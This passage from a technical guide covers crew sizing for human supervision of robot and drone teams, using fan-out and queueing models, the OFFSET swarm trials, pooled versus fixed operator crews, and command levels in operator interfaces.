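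To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most with some military or flying background, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes. Operators changed the plans when threats or targets changed and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Three people used each of four scheduling displays: a table of text; a graphical timeline; a timeline that also flagged busy periods ahead and recommended changes; and a timeline whose software armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

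Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queueing. Some operators forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. When the waits from the harder session were put into Cummings and Mitchell's formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The 36 per cent fall came with the most automated display, which should have kept interactions and queues short. Cummings and Mitchell attribute that fall to delays in noticing problems. The valley drones' drop from 7 to 3.7, or 48 per cent, is within this range.

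Users of the display that made recommendations unexpectedly became absorbed in perfecting the schedule when they had nothing else to do, and following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. In the harder session, they took significantly longer to notice problems than people whose software armed and fired automatically. So a decision aid can shorten each interaction and still reduce the number of drones a person can supervise.

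Everyone in the experiment had four drones, so nobody tested whether capacity really ended where the formula put it. Only three people used each display. The software also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was taking no action, so some of that time may have been spent thinking. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

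The formula also counts some of the operator's time twice when drones queue. While drone 2 waits, the operator is working on drone 1, so the same time is counted as drone 1's interaction time and again as drone 2's waiting time. The length of the queue also depends on the number of drones, which the formula is meant to find.

### The same drones as a queue

Operations researchers have long used a model of a mechanic who looks after a fixed set of machines, and it suits an operator supervising a fixed set of drones. The number of requests waiting at any time is limited, because a drone that has requested help cannot request it again until it has received it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* similarly describes supervision as a flow of tasks through a system.

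Suppose that the drones' times alone still average 120 seconds and the interactions 20 seconds, but that both now vary at random with an exponential distribution. Short times are then common and long ones occasional, and a drone that has been flying for three minutes is no more likely to call in the next second than one that has just set off. Let N be the number of drones and n the number out of action, whether waiting or with the operator. The remaining N − n drones produce calls at a rate of (N − n) ÷ 120 per second, and the operator clears calls at a rate of 1 ÷ 20 per second. Over a long mission, the crew must go from n to n + 1 drones out of action as often as it goes back, so the probabilities obey

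P(n + 1) = P(n) × (N − n) × 20 ÷ 120.

For seven drones, the state with none out of action has a weight of 1. Multiplying that by 7/6, then the result by 6/6, then by 5/6 and so on down to 1/6 gives weights of 1.167, 1.167, 0.972, 0.648, 0.324, 0.108 and 0.018 for the states with one to seven drones out of action. The eight weights total 5.404. The operator is idle only when no drone is out of action, which is 1 ÷ 5.404, or 18.5 per cent, of the time, and so is busy for about 81 per cent of it.

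An operator who is busy 81 per cent of the time with 20-second jobs finishes one every 24.5 seconds, or seven in about 172 seconds, which is the average length of one drone's full cycle. Subtracting 120 seconds of flying and 20 seconds with the operator leaves an average wait of 32 seconds. For four drones, the weights are 1, 0.667, 0.333, 0.111 and 0.019, so the operator is busy about 53 per cent of the time and a call waits 11 seconds on average.

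| Drones | Operator busy | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait | Average number flying without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 41% | 11 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 53% | 16 s | 3.8 |
| 6 | 74% | 64% | 23 s | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 32 s | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 92% | 69 s | 5.7 |

The fan-out of 7 would be right if the drones called for help in perfect rotation. Seven jobs of exactly 20 seconds would fill a 140-second cycle, so the operator would never rest and no drone would wait. When the times vary, two drones sometimes call together and one has to wait. At other times no drone calls, and the operator cannot use that idle time to make up for earlier delays. In both cases a drone averages 120 seconds on its own and 20 seconds with the operator, so a ratio of averages gives the same fan-out. With seven drones calling at random, the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the mission,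 yet nearly three-quarters of calls have to wait.

The queueing model also resolves the problem with Cummings and Mitchell's formula. Suppose that each call goes unnoticed for 10 seconds before it joins the queue. With five drones, the model gives an average of 15 seconds in the queue, which produced the estimate that one operator could supervise only 3.7. With four drones, the queueing time drops to 10 seconds and the formula gives 120 ÷ (20 + 10 + 10) + 1 = 4.0, so the estimate matches the crew size used to calculate the waits. Designers who measure waits in one crew should therefore expect different waits in a crew of another size.

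Whether four is the right number depends on how busy the operator can be and how long a drone can wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, an operator could supervise at most five of these drones. But "busy" here counts only the time spent answering calls. If the operator must also talk on the radio and examine pictures of possible hikers, those tasks may take up the 36 per cent of the time left over with five drones. An average wait of 16 seconds may also be harmless for a drone that can hover but dangerous for one that cannot. Estimates that involve deadlines, or operators who share a pool of robots, need a fuller model.

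### Robots that cooperate, differ or fail together

All these calculations treat the robots as independent. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, the difficulty of dividing attention among independent robots grows in proportion to their number, but it grows faster if the robots must coordinate closely and the person has to manage the coordination.

An extension of the neglect-time model measures this extra burden as coordination demand, the part of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend on its partners to keep them in step:

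coordination demand = time spent on partner robots ÷ neglect time.

Two of the drones might carry a net between them. If the operator can leave one alone for 120 seconds but must spend 40 of those seconds adjusting the other, the coordination demand is 0.33. The remaining 80 seconds are enough for four more independent drones, making six instead of seven. If the pair needs constant adjustment, the coordination demand is 1 and the operator has no time for any other drone. Increasing each drone's autonomy may not help much, but software that makes one drone follow the other would help, because the operator would no longer have to synchronise them.

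Even for partners with a modest coordination demand, this calculation overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise. An operator can leave an independent drone waiting while finishing another task, but when two drones hold up a net together, the operator has to correct one at the moment the other needs it. Each drone's neglect time also depends on its partner, because neither can do its job if the other stops.

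For a team with mixed types of robot, the designer instead adds up the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. A valley drone takes one-seventh. A ground robot that can run for 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help takes one-third. Two of each take up 95 per cent of the operator's time, before allowing for any waiting. With equal numbers of the two types, the shares reach 100 per cent at 4.2 robots. Averaging the robots would give a neglect time of 80 seconds and a fan-out of 5, which is too high because the ground robots need help much more often.

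False alarms also take up the operator's time. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the standard fan-out measure assumes ideal conditions. If each valley drone raised one false alarm per cycle and the operator took 10 seconds to dismiss it, each drone would take up 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 140, and fan-out would drop from 7 to 4.7.

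Calls that come in bursts can cause long waits even when the long-run averages are correct. Smoke drifting across the valley could make all seven drones call at once. The last would wait 120 seconds while the operator dealt with the other six, and the average wait would be 60 seconds, almost double the queueing model's prediction for random calls. Similarly, in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the queueing in the harder session for users of the display that made recommendations came from a few long queues. These formed late in the session, when several difficult replanning jobs arrived together. A designer who expects bursts should calculate the wait for the worst plausible burst as well as the average wait.

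### Neglect time depends on the operator too

Olsen and Wood's trouble with measuring neglect time led Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) to propose a new model in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the operator thinks it can. Their model separates the two. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, the potential fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets further from the robot's ability.

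The valley drones show why an error in either direction matters, although this example uses the older formulas, not the new model's. Suppose the drones can still manage 120 seconds alone. An operator who trusts them for only 60 seconds, and spends 20 seconds on each early visit, has a fan-out of 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. An operator who trusts them for 180 seconds, and doesn't look before then, leaves each one stuck for a minute. Counting that minute as a wait gives a fan-out of 120 ÷ (20 + 60) + 1 = 2.5. The drones are the same in both cases, so improving only their autonomy may bring little benefit.

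Perkins and colleagues found that the new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test setting and found that, after correcting for measurement error, only the new model's predictions stayed within bounds. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same advantage across three experiments. Michael Goodrich, a co-author of *Fan-Out Revisited*, is one of the critics and helped devise the original metric. But most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the model. A designer would also have to measure an operator's expectations before using the model, and those expectations may change as the operator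 gains experience with the robots.

The dissertation also extends the model to group commands, which break the assumption of one interaction per robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. If a single 20-second interaction could serve four valley drones, the basic formula would allow seven groups, or 28 drones, provided that no drone ever needed individual help. The field studies cited in *GURU*, in which one person supervised 100 robots, came from a programme on swarm tactics, so the formula for individually tasked robots is a poor guide to them. Perkins finds that group commands are necessary at large scale but make it harder for the operator to see what individual robots are doing and to direct them. Coactive design requires this observability and directability, and an operator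 would need them most when a single drone got stuck.

### What happens as the number of robots grows

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 air vehicles, or from one to eight ground vehicles. The ranges are wide because the vehicles differed in autonomy. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues did a meta-analysis of studies of both kinds of vehicle and used it to propose a hierarchical model of what an operator has to control.

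*Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013), another meta-analysis, concluded that each extra vehicle adds less to what the mission achieves, and that beyond some point more vehicles appear to reduce the total. The queue explains why each extra vehicle adds less. Going from four valley drones to seven adds only 1.7 to the average number flying without help, and no number of drones could bring that average above six. The FleetScape pilots' total output showed similar diminishing gains.

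However, the simple queue cannot explain an actual loss, because its operator works at the same speed no matter how many drones there are. The total can fall only if the operator performs worse in some way as drones are added. Interactions may take longer, as they did with Olsen and Wood's slower robots, or the operator may miss more problems.

Overloaded operators may also drop tasks. *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues, 2011) models this for a single Predator, a large military drone, as a step towards a model of several. A queueing model treats the operator as either busy or free, but the Predator model allows some tasks to overlap. It rates each task's demand on five resources (vision, hearing, thinking, speech and movement) and adds a penalty when two tasks compete. On a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.8 for talking while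 listening and 0.4 for working a control while listening. Above a "red line" of total workload, the operator abandons a task, and the model has to predict which one and for how long. The researchers had not yet checked the model against performance in a Predator simulation, but it suggests one reason waits could grow faster than a queueing model predicts. An overloaded operator may stop checking the map and so not notice that a drone needs help.

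The same calculation applies to robot learning. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on hard jobs, such as fitting a disk over a rod, by having it also practise the easier reverse. One program attempts the hard job and another undoes it, so the arm usually resets the scene itself. When that fails, the arm returns to its home position and waits for a person to reset the scene. Over a full training run, the arm worked for 17 to 41 minutes, depending on the job, and a person spent 21 to 45 seconds on these resets.

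From these times, Qiao and colleagues estimated how busy one person would be with ten such robots:

share of the operator's time = number of robots × intervention time ÷ robot running time.

For the disk, that is 10 × 21 ÷ 2,472, or 8.5 per cent. The other three jobs were 22.3, 23.6 and 30.8 per cent. These figures extrapolate from trials with one robot, and nobody supervised ten. The calculation assumes that every robot would behave like the first and has no separate term for noticing that a robot has stopped or remembering what it was doing. Qiao and colleagues state that the averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. They suggest staggering the robots' schedules and queueing any calls that still overlap, but have not measured whether this would help.

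Even so, ten robots look far more manageable here than in the valley, where ten drones would keep their operator busy 96 per cent of the time. The arms need help less often, and an arm that has to wait can pause at its home position while the others keep working.

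## Choosing the number and roles of the people in the crew

The fan-out formulas leave out the people who change batteries, keep the radio network running, decide where to search next and carry broken robots home. A ratio such as "one operator to 100 robots" is therefore a poor guide to how many people a crew needs. That ratio is based on a real trial, whose details show how much it omits.

### One commander and 100 robots

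OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a DARPA programme in which two teams of engineers built large mixed groups of drones and ground robots for missions in towns. It ended in November 2021 with a field exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the people who commanded one of the two swarms. *GURU* cites this work for its example of one person supervising 100 robots.

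The commander worked in a room out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset. Before each run, the team prepared a mission plan divided into stages. The commander gave a signal to start each stage. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building, and let the software pick suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and drones flew back by themselves when their batteries ran low.

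On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles ready, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander controlled in the same way. (The 93 is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown for that day adds up to 86.) On 16 November, when official visitors came to watch, the team planned to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once, but 74 set off within the first 35 minutes. Later in the shift, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though fewer were moving at any one moment.

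Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate total workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Twelve shifts, four of them held indoors with simulated vehicles only, produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

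Despite that average, the commander was overloaded at times. While the visitors were watching, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, as the commander tried to free blocked vehicles and send out more. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing, almost nothing was flying, and the commander was trying to get the system going again with 30 simulated vehicles.

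Fleet size explains little of this. On 14 November, with the 86 or 93 physical vehicles and at least 80 simulated ones, one commander's estimates showed overload 0.5 per cent of the time. Three days earlier, with only 26 simulated vehicles, the same commander's estimates had shown overload 9.5 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the speech sensor was missing on the earlier day, but it suggests that workload doesn't rise steadily with the number of robots.

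The commanders' accounts suggest a better explanation, which is that one person was no longer enough when the commander could not rely on the automation. One felt "red lined" when the software assigned drones without distinguishing real ones from simulated ones. The commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. At another point, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander recalled, "We were flying blind."

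The workload figures have serious limits. Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The visual part of the score therefore could not rise when the commander had too much to look at, although the job depends heavily on sight. They filled in speech the same way for some shifts. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress seems to have pushed up the estimates of physical workload. Because there are errors in both directions, the 3.2 per cent figure is imprecise.

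The task was also easier than a real search because the targets were printed tags that the robots' software could read, and the commander used no live video. A crew looking for hikers would have to interpret pictures as well as do everything the commander did. The trial does show that a highly practised person can direct about 100 vehicles over a shift of up to three and a half hours if the software chooses the robots and recognises the targets. It had only two commanders, both developers, so it can't show how many soldiers or rescuers could do the same.

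### The people around the commander

The commander had colleagues who watched for danger in the streets, changed the drones' batteries and ran the software that passed commands to the vehicles. One, the "mobile medic", walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that simulated enemies had disabled. Another told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. The researcher who was measuring the commander's workload also did part of the crew's work by relaying radio messages. Both commanders said that talking with colleagues added to their load, so the helpers offset some of the work they saved.

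The other OFFSET team, at the defence company Northrop Grumman, described its crew more fully. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the team settled on five roles over five large field experiments, partly by finding out how much responsibility one person could carry:

| Role | Job | People at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission unfolds | 1 |
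| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into commands to the robots and reports what they find | 1 |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and the robots, and fixes faults remotely | 1 |
| Field operations officer | Runs launch, recovery, maintenance and safety | 1 |
| Field support | Set out, recover and service the robots | 8–9 |

An engineer from the radio supplier also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people. The two teams used "commander" differently. At Northrop Grumman, the commander followed events on the interface but gave the robots no orders. The operator gave orders to as many as 174 physical vehicles, with 12 or 13 other people in support, so the whole crew had about 13 robots per person.

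The team expects to need fewer field staff as the hardware matures, and some of the staff were there only because a large experiment needs extra safety cover. The team tried a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically, but its two landing pads would become congested if many drones had to leave at once, so it suited a small number of drones flying in relays. A crew that needs 80 drones in the air within minutes would still need people to lay them out.

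The mission was also narrower than one might expect from the ratio. The operator could send out all the available robots with nine commands, but the swarm mostly scouted because position errors kept ground robots from entering buildings. When hardware or automation fell short, the operator sometimes had no useful order to give, and robots sat idle.

The most useful lesson for military crews may be to separate the roles of commander and operator. The Northrop Grumman team compared its commander to the leader of a platoon or company, and its operator to the Army specialists who now fly single drones. A leader who also works the controls has less attention for the rest of the unit. In the Afghanistan trial, one robot needed two soldiers for a similar reason.

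### Fixed crews and pooled crews

A crew with two or more operators also needs a rule for which operator helps which robot. In a fixed crew, each operator has their own robots. In a pooled crew, any operator may help any robot, so operators can avoid sitting idle while a colleague's robots wait, but they have to keep track of what the others are doing.

In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared dividing robots between two operators with sharing them, using 24 pairs of people and 24 simulated search robots. The robots explored by themselves. The operators watched the camera pictures for victims, marked them on a map, and could steer a robot by hand to get a better view. In half the pairs, each operator had 12 robots and could not see the pictures from their partner's robots. The other pairs shared all 24, and a label showed when a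 partner was steering one. Every pair did three 25-minute sessions.

Pooling did not significantly change how many victims the pairs found, missed or marked wrongly, but it lowered the workload that people reported. This difference was mainly in the ratings of the more heavily loaded member of each pair. The less loaded member's ratings were about the same with or without pooling. Partners in pooled crews also differed more in how many victims each found.

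Gao and colleagues take these two results together as a sign of backup behaviour, in which team members help a colleague who has fallen behind or correct a colleague's mistakes. In a pooled crew, a stronger operator could take on more of the robots, and the weaker one would feel less pressed. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from ratings and scores, not from a count of how often people helped each other.

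Backing each other up took more conversation. Pooled pairs talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, or 12 per cent of the time, against 53 seconds, or 4 per cent, for fixed pairs. In pooled crews, the pairs that talked more also made fewer errors. Perhaps they caught each other's mistakes, although more careful pairs may also talk more. Most partners were strangers and nobody had trained them to coordinate, so a practised crew might need to talk less.

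Some pairs worked out a compromise on their own, dividing the robots by number or area at the start, then handling robots from each other's share when one operator got busy. Other pairs announced each robot they took. Starting with a division and letting operators cross it looks like a sensible default, though the experiment did not test it separately.

The experiment also tested a prompt for operators to move on after 30 seconds with one robot. In fixed crews, the prompt reduced the average time between a victim appearing on camera and being marked on the map from 103 seconds to 88. When the software instead forced the operator to switch robots, the time rose to 129 seconds, possibly because people had to work out again what they were looking at. Neither version made a significant difference in pooled crews, which had less need of a prompt because a partner could start on a new victim while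 the first operator was busy.

Gao and colleagues built a simulation from the experiment's data to explore when backup matters. In one test, they made the second operator up to six times slower than before. The slow operator ended up busy for about three times as long as their partner in a fixed crew, but only about one and a half times as long in a pooled crew, where the number of missed victims also rose more slowly. Pooling also helped when most victims appeared to one operator's robots. When the work was spread evenly, there was little for backup to correct. If one member of an evenly loaded crew slacked off, a fixed division shared the work more fairly, because the other member of a pooled crew picked up what the slacker left.

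The simulation closely reproduced the experiment's results, but this was an easy test because the researchers had set many of its values using data from the same sessions. Its main conclusion is still plausible and fits earlier studies of human teams that Gao and colleagues cite. The benefits of pooling outweigh its drawbacks if work arrives unevenly and nobody can predict whose robots will need help.

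The last OFFSET shift offers a small real-world comparison. Two commanders shared 140 physical vehicles, one taking the west side of the town and the other the east. One said the arrangement lowered their workload, and trusted the partner to speak up near the boundary. The other said it raised theirs, because there was more chatter in the room and it was hard to tell whose order had caused odd events near the middle of town. Even a fixed division therefore needs a rule about what happens at the border. Only the commander who reported a lower workload wore sensors. These showed no overload, but network failures left both commanders with little to do for long stretches.

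### Specialists and spare capacity

Gao's pairs did identical jobs, but Whetten and colleagues in Michael Goodrich's laboratory studied crews with two kinds of work to divide. They had 16 people work alone and 32 in pairs on a simulated bomb-disposal exercise. Some participants had only six robots, which searched for bombs inside buildings and needed close steering. The others had the same six plus eight that swept for mines outdoors and needed much less attention. Both partners could command every robot and send each other typed messages, but nobody assigned them roles.

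In the version with mines, many pairs split the work by type. The partner who found more mines averaged 26, and the other about four. The researchers measured each pair's specialisation as the difference in how many mine-sweepers the two partners were running. Pairs that specialised more found many more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but specialising in bombs had almost no correlation with the number of bombs found (−0.04).

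The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only about eight pairs, as the 16 pairs were divided between the two versions of the task. The score can also be high only if at least one partner runs many mine-sweepers, and running more of them is bound to find more mines. Designers can conclude that people will often specialise without being told to, and that the lighter, more automated job suits a specialist. The study is weaker evidence that assigning specialists would improve results.

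Adding a second person raised output surprisingly little. Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines in 20 minutes, compared with 28 for people working alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to what they call task diffusion. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once those were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. But people in pairs were under much less strain. Each answered 42 per cent more of the questions that a "commander" sent as a side task, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. The crew had gained spare capacity, meaning time and attention left over from its routine work.

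Since the exercise gave people little chance to use that spare capacity, Whetten and colleagues simulated how it might affect performance. Their model builds on neglect time, so a fully loaded operator returns to each robot just as its performance falls to the lowest acceptable level. An operator with time to spare can return sooner or stay longer, which keeps the robot's performance higher. Total performance peaked when the operator kept half of their capacity free. In a further simulation, two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication.

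The 50 per cent figure should not be used as a design rule because, as Whetten and colleagues say, it depends on the model's settings. With one important setting, a fully loaded operator leaves each robot at only a tenth of its best possible performance, so extra attention could improve it greatly. A drone that sweeps its area equally well whether or not somebody is watching would gain far less. The reason to keep spare operator capacity for such drones is that several may need help at once.

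### Several pilots sharing many aircraft

Aviation researchers use "m:N" for operations in which m pilots jointly manage N aircraft. By November 2024, five US companies had certificates to deliver packages this way in limited areas. Research on how the pilots should share the aircraft is less advanced than one might expect from the name.

In 2025, Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, estimated how busy radio calls alone would keep the pilot of a group of air taxis. Flights ran between San Jose and San Francisco, and a northbound flight required seven calls to air traffic control. In an earlier NASA experiment with 12 licensed pilots, the average call had taken about 14 seconds. The researchers simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to 12 and used the results in a standard queueing formula:

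| Aircraft | Pilot busy with calls | Chance that a call need not wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 72% | 6 s |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | 10 s |
| 8 | 55% | 45% | 17 s |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 30 s |
| 12 | 80% | 20% | 56 s |

Tripling the fleet makes the average wait more than nine times as long. Saephan and Sadler use the same 70 per cent limit on busy time as Cummings and Mitchell. They add a lower limit of 40 per cent, based on research in which operators did worse when they were busy for less time than that, which means that a crew can have too much spare capacity. By those limits, one pilot could manage six to ten aircraft. The upper end is optimistic because the calculation counts only radio calls and allows no time for switching between aircraft. In the earlier experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of NASA's scale.

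Averages also don't show how calls cluster. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot worked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, some of the least busy had the longest queues, because calls came in dense clusters separated by quiet periods. A designer who looked only at the averages would assign too few people to those runs.

All these figures are for one pilot. Saephan and Sadler mention a version of the model in which several pilots serve the same queue, but did not run it. They also report that NASA's working group on such operations suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, not the number of aircraft. The experience of the OFFSET commander who struggled more with 26 vehicles than with a far larger fleet fits that suggestion well.

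*Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, a 2023 NASA paper by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, describes a crew in which several "tactical operators" each look after their own delivery drones and a fleet area manager supervises the operators. Each of the twelve pilots in the study supervised 12 simulated drones delivering food in San Diego, and had to reroute two or four of them whenever part of the airspace closed. The fleet manager and the other operators were imaginary, so the study did not test how people share a fleet. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands and a researcher entered them, so two people split the work of one operator.

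After excluding the first two pilots because of faults in the scenarios, Chandarana and colleagues trained software to predict whether a pilot would rate the workload above or below the median. It was right 76 per cent of the time for effort, 75 per cent for mental demand and 64 to 66 per cent for frustration and time pressure. Guessing would be right about half the time. For effort, the best predictors were the number of drones affected by the closure and the time the pilot took to send out the first new route. These figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because the researchers tried every combination of seven measures on data from ten people and reported the best.

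Chandarana and colleagues ultimately aimed to detect when a pilot is close to overload and suggest handing some drones to another pilot for a while. This would give a fixed crew some of the benefits of pooling without requiring everyone to watch every drone. But a handover adds work just when the crew is busiest, because the pilot who receives a drone has to find out where it is and what has gone wrong. Chandarana and colleagues left handovers to later research.

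### Working out a crew for the valley search

A designer can combine these findings by listing the roles, estimating the peak demand on each, deciding who covers for whom, and then checking how much capacity is left. The valley search with six drones illustrates these steps. Its figures are invented, and a real crew would get its own by timing the busiest ten minutes of a rehearsal.

The list of roles has to include jobs that involve no screen:

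| Job | Peak demand on one person's time | Who does it | Who covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help drones that call | 86% | Drone operator | Search leader |
| Check pictures of possible hikers | 75% | Image reviewer | Search leader |
| Plan the search and talk on the radio | 20% | Search leader | Image reviewer |
| Change batteries and keep the launch area safe | 60% | Field hand | A second rescuer on site |

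Six drones that each need one-seventh of a person's time take up 86 per cent of it. The queueing model gives a lower figure, 74 per cent, because it allows for waiting. Checking three suspected hikers a minute, at 15 seconds each, takes up 75 per cent of a person's time. If each of the six drones lands every 20 minutes and needs two minutes of attention each time, the field hand is busy for 36 minutes in the hour.

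The field hand can manage a 60 per cent workload only if the drones land at different times. If the crew launches all six together, the drones will also return together, and the last will wait ten minutes for its battery. Launching one about every three minutes prevents this queue without adding anyone to the crew.

The other three jobs add up to 181 per cent of one person's time. With a limit of 70 per cent each, they need 181 ÷ 70 = 2.6 people, which means three. If those three keep to their own jobs, the operator and the reviewer are both over the limit while the leader is mostly free. If the leader helps them both, the load averages 60 per cent each. Gao's pairs spent about eight percentage points more of their time talking when they pooled their work, and adding the same amount here gives 68 per cent, just inside the limit.

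It also means the leader spends more time on other people's jobs than on leading. The Northrop Grumman team kept its commander off the controls, and a rescue service that can spare a fourth person should probably do the same. In a crew of three, the leader needs enough practice on the interface to step in quickly, and the crew needs an agreed signal for requesting help.

The designer should then check the plan with one person missing. If the reviewer is called away, the remaining two would each have to work about 90 per cent of the time, not counting the time they spend talking to each other. Bringing two drones home reduces both the calls and the pictures, but still leaves them at 72 per cent including talk, while bringing three home leaves them at 58 per cent. The crew should agree before the flight how many drones to bring home if someone is called away, because two overloaded people would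 find it hard to work that out.

Finally, the crew needs enough spare capacity for the worst plausible burst of calls. If smoke makes all six drones call together, as in the earlier example, an operator working alone reaches the last one after 100 seconds. With the leader's help, that falls to 40 seconds, and if the reviewer also helps, to 20. The reviewer would be busy with drones for 40 seconds, during which nobody would be checking pictures, so the software must hold any alert about a possible hiker until somebody has looked at it.

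## Designing the operator's interface

In the valley crew, the operator takes 20 seconds to help a drone and the reviewer takes 15 seconds to check a picture. Both times depend on which commands the interface accepts and what it displays. If each command covers more work, the operator gives fewer commands, but the robot has to fill in more of the details. A display that shows less can make trouble easier to spot, as long as it still shows any drone that needs help.

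### Commands, from steering to plays

Operators can command robots at roughly four levels:

| Command | Example in the valley | What the operator gives up | What the robot must be able to do | When to drop to a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Edge round a pine with the sticks | Time for the other drones | Stay stable and stop when the sticks are released | There is none |
| Waypoints | Fly to these four points at 40 metres | The exact path between points | Know its position and avoid obstacles | It has lost its position, or the last few metres need precision |
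| Area goal | Search this slope | The route, and who covers which part | Plan a route and share the ground with others | The drones keep missing a gully |
| Play | Search the ridge in relays | Which drones go, and when | Tell when a step is finished and replace a drone that drops out | The software picks an unsuitable drone |

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets one operator move a single robot or a whole team between such levels during a mission. In a 40-minute test in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon, the operator steered one scouting robot for only 0.1 per cent of the mission. A robot that had to hold instruments against rocks needed steering for 12.4 per cent, mainly to position it before a measurement. A third robot needed steering for 17 per cent because of a software and network fault. Operators therefore still need manual control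 for precise work and for when automation fails, even if they rarely use it otherwise.

Returning to a higher level of autonomy should be as easy as dropping to a lower one. In FleetScape, the headset interface for inspecting buildings, a pilot can send a drone to another wall by placing waypoints on a miniature city. When the drone reaches the last waypoint, it resumes automatic inspection at the nearest surface. The pilot doesn't have to remember to switch it back, which removes one opportunity for a mode error.

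For area goals, Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, built a tablet on which the operator double-taps, shades a region with a finger and double-taps again. The screen varies its friction so that buildings feel different from open ground, and the operator can draw without looking down. The software turns the shading into a target for how the robots should divide their time. If the gully has 60 per cent of the weight, the robots should spend 60 per cent of their time there. Each robot plans its movements to reduce

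mismatch = sum of weight × (time pattern achieved − time pattern wanted)².

Each term compares the two patterns at one spatial scale, and differences at broad scales count for more than differences at fine ones. Every robot is responsible for the whole region and shares a summary of where it has been. If one loses its radio link, it keeps covering the region alone, which wastes effort but leaves no area uncovered. Prabhakar and colleagues ran the system on four rovers in an OFFSET field exercise. The exercise showed that the system can turn an operator's touch input into rover movement, but not how well an operator can predict where a particular rover will go next.

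A play is a named, prepared group behaviour that an operator can call with one command and then adjust. OFFSET's "tactics", such as cordoning an area or exploring indoors, come close to this. Drones with low batteries could swap out automatically. Adams and colleagues report that the commander could name the vehicles for a tactic, give a group label, or leave the choice to the software. The commander could call a tactic by filling in every field, by pointing at a building and correcting a partly completed form, or by pointing and executing at once. Filling in every field gave the most control but took the longest. A good play needs both the quick call and the slow one, because the commander who had to pick out simulated drones by hand could not have done so with the quick call alone.

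### A trial of mixed levels

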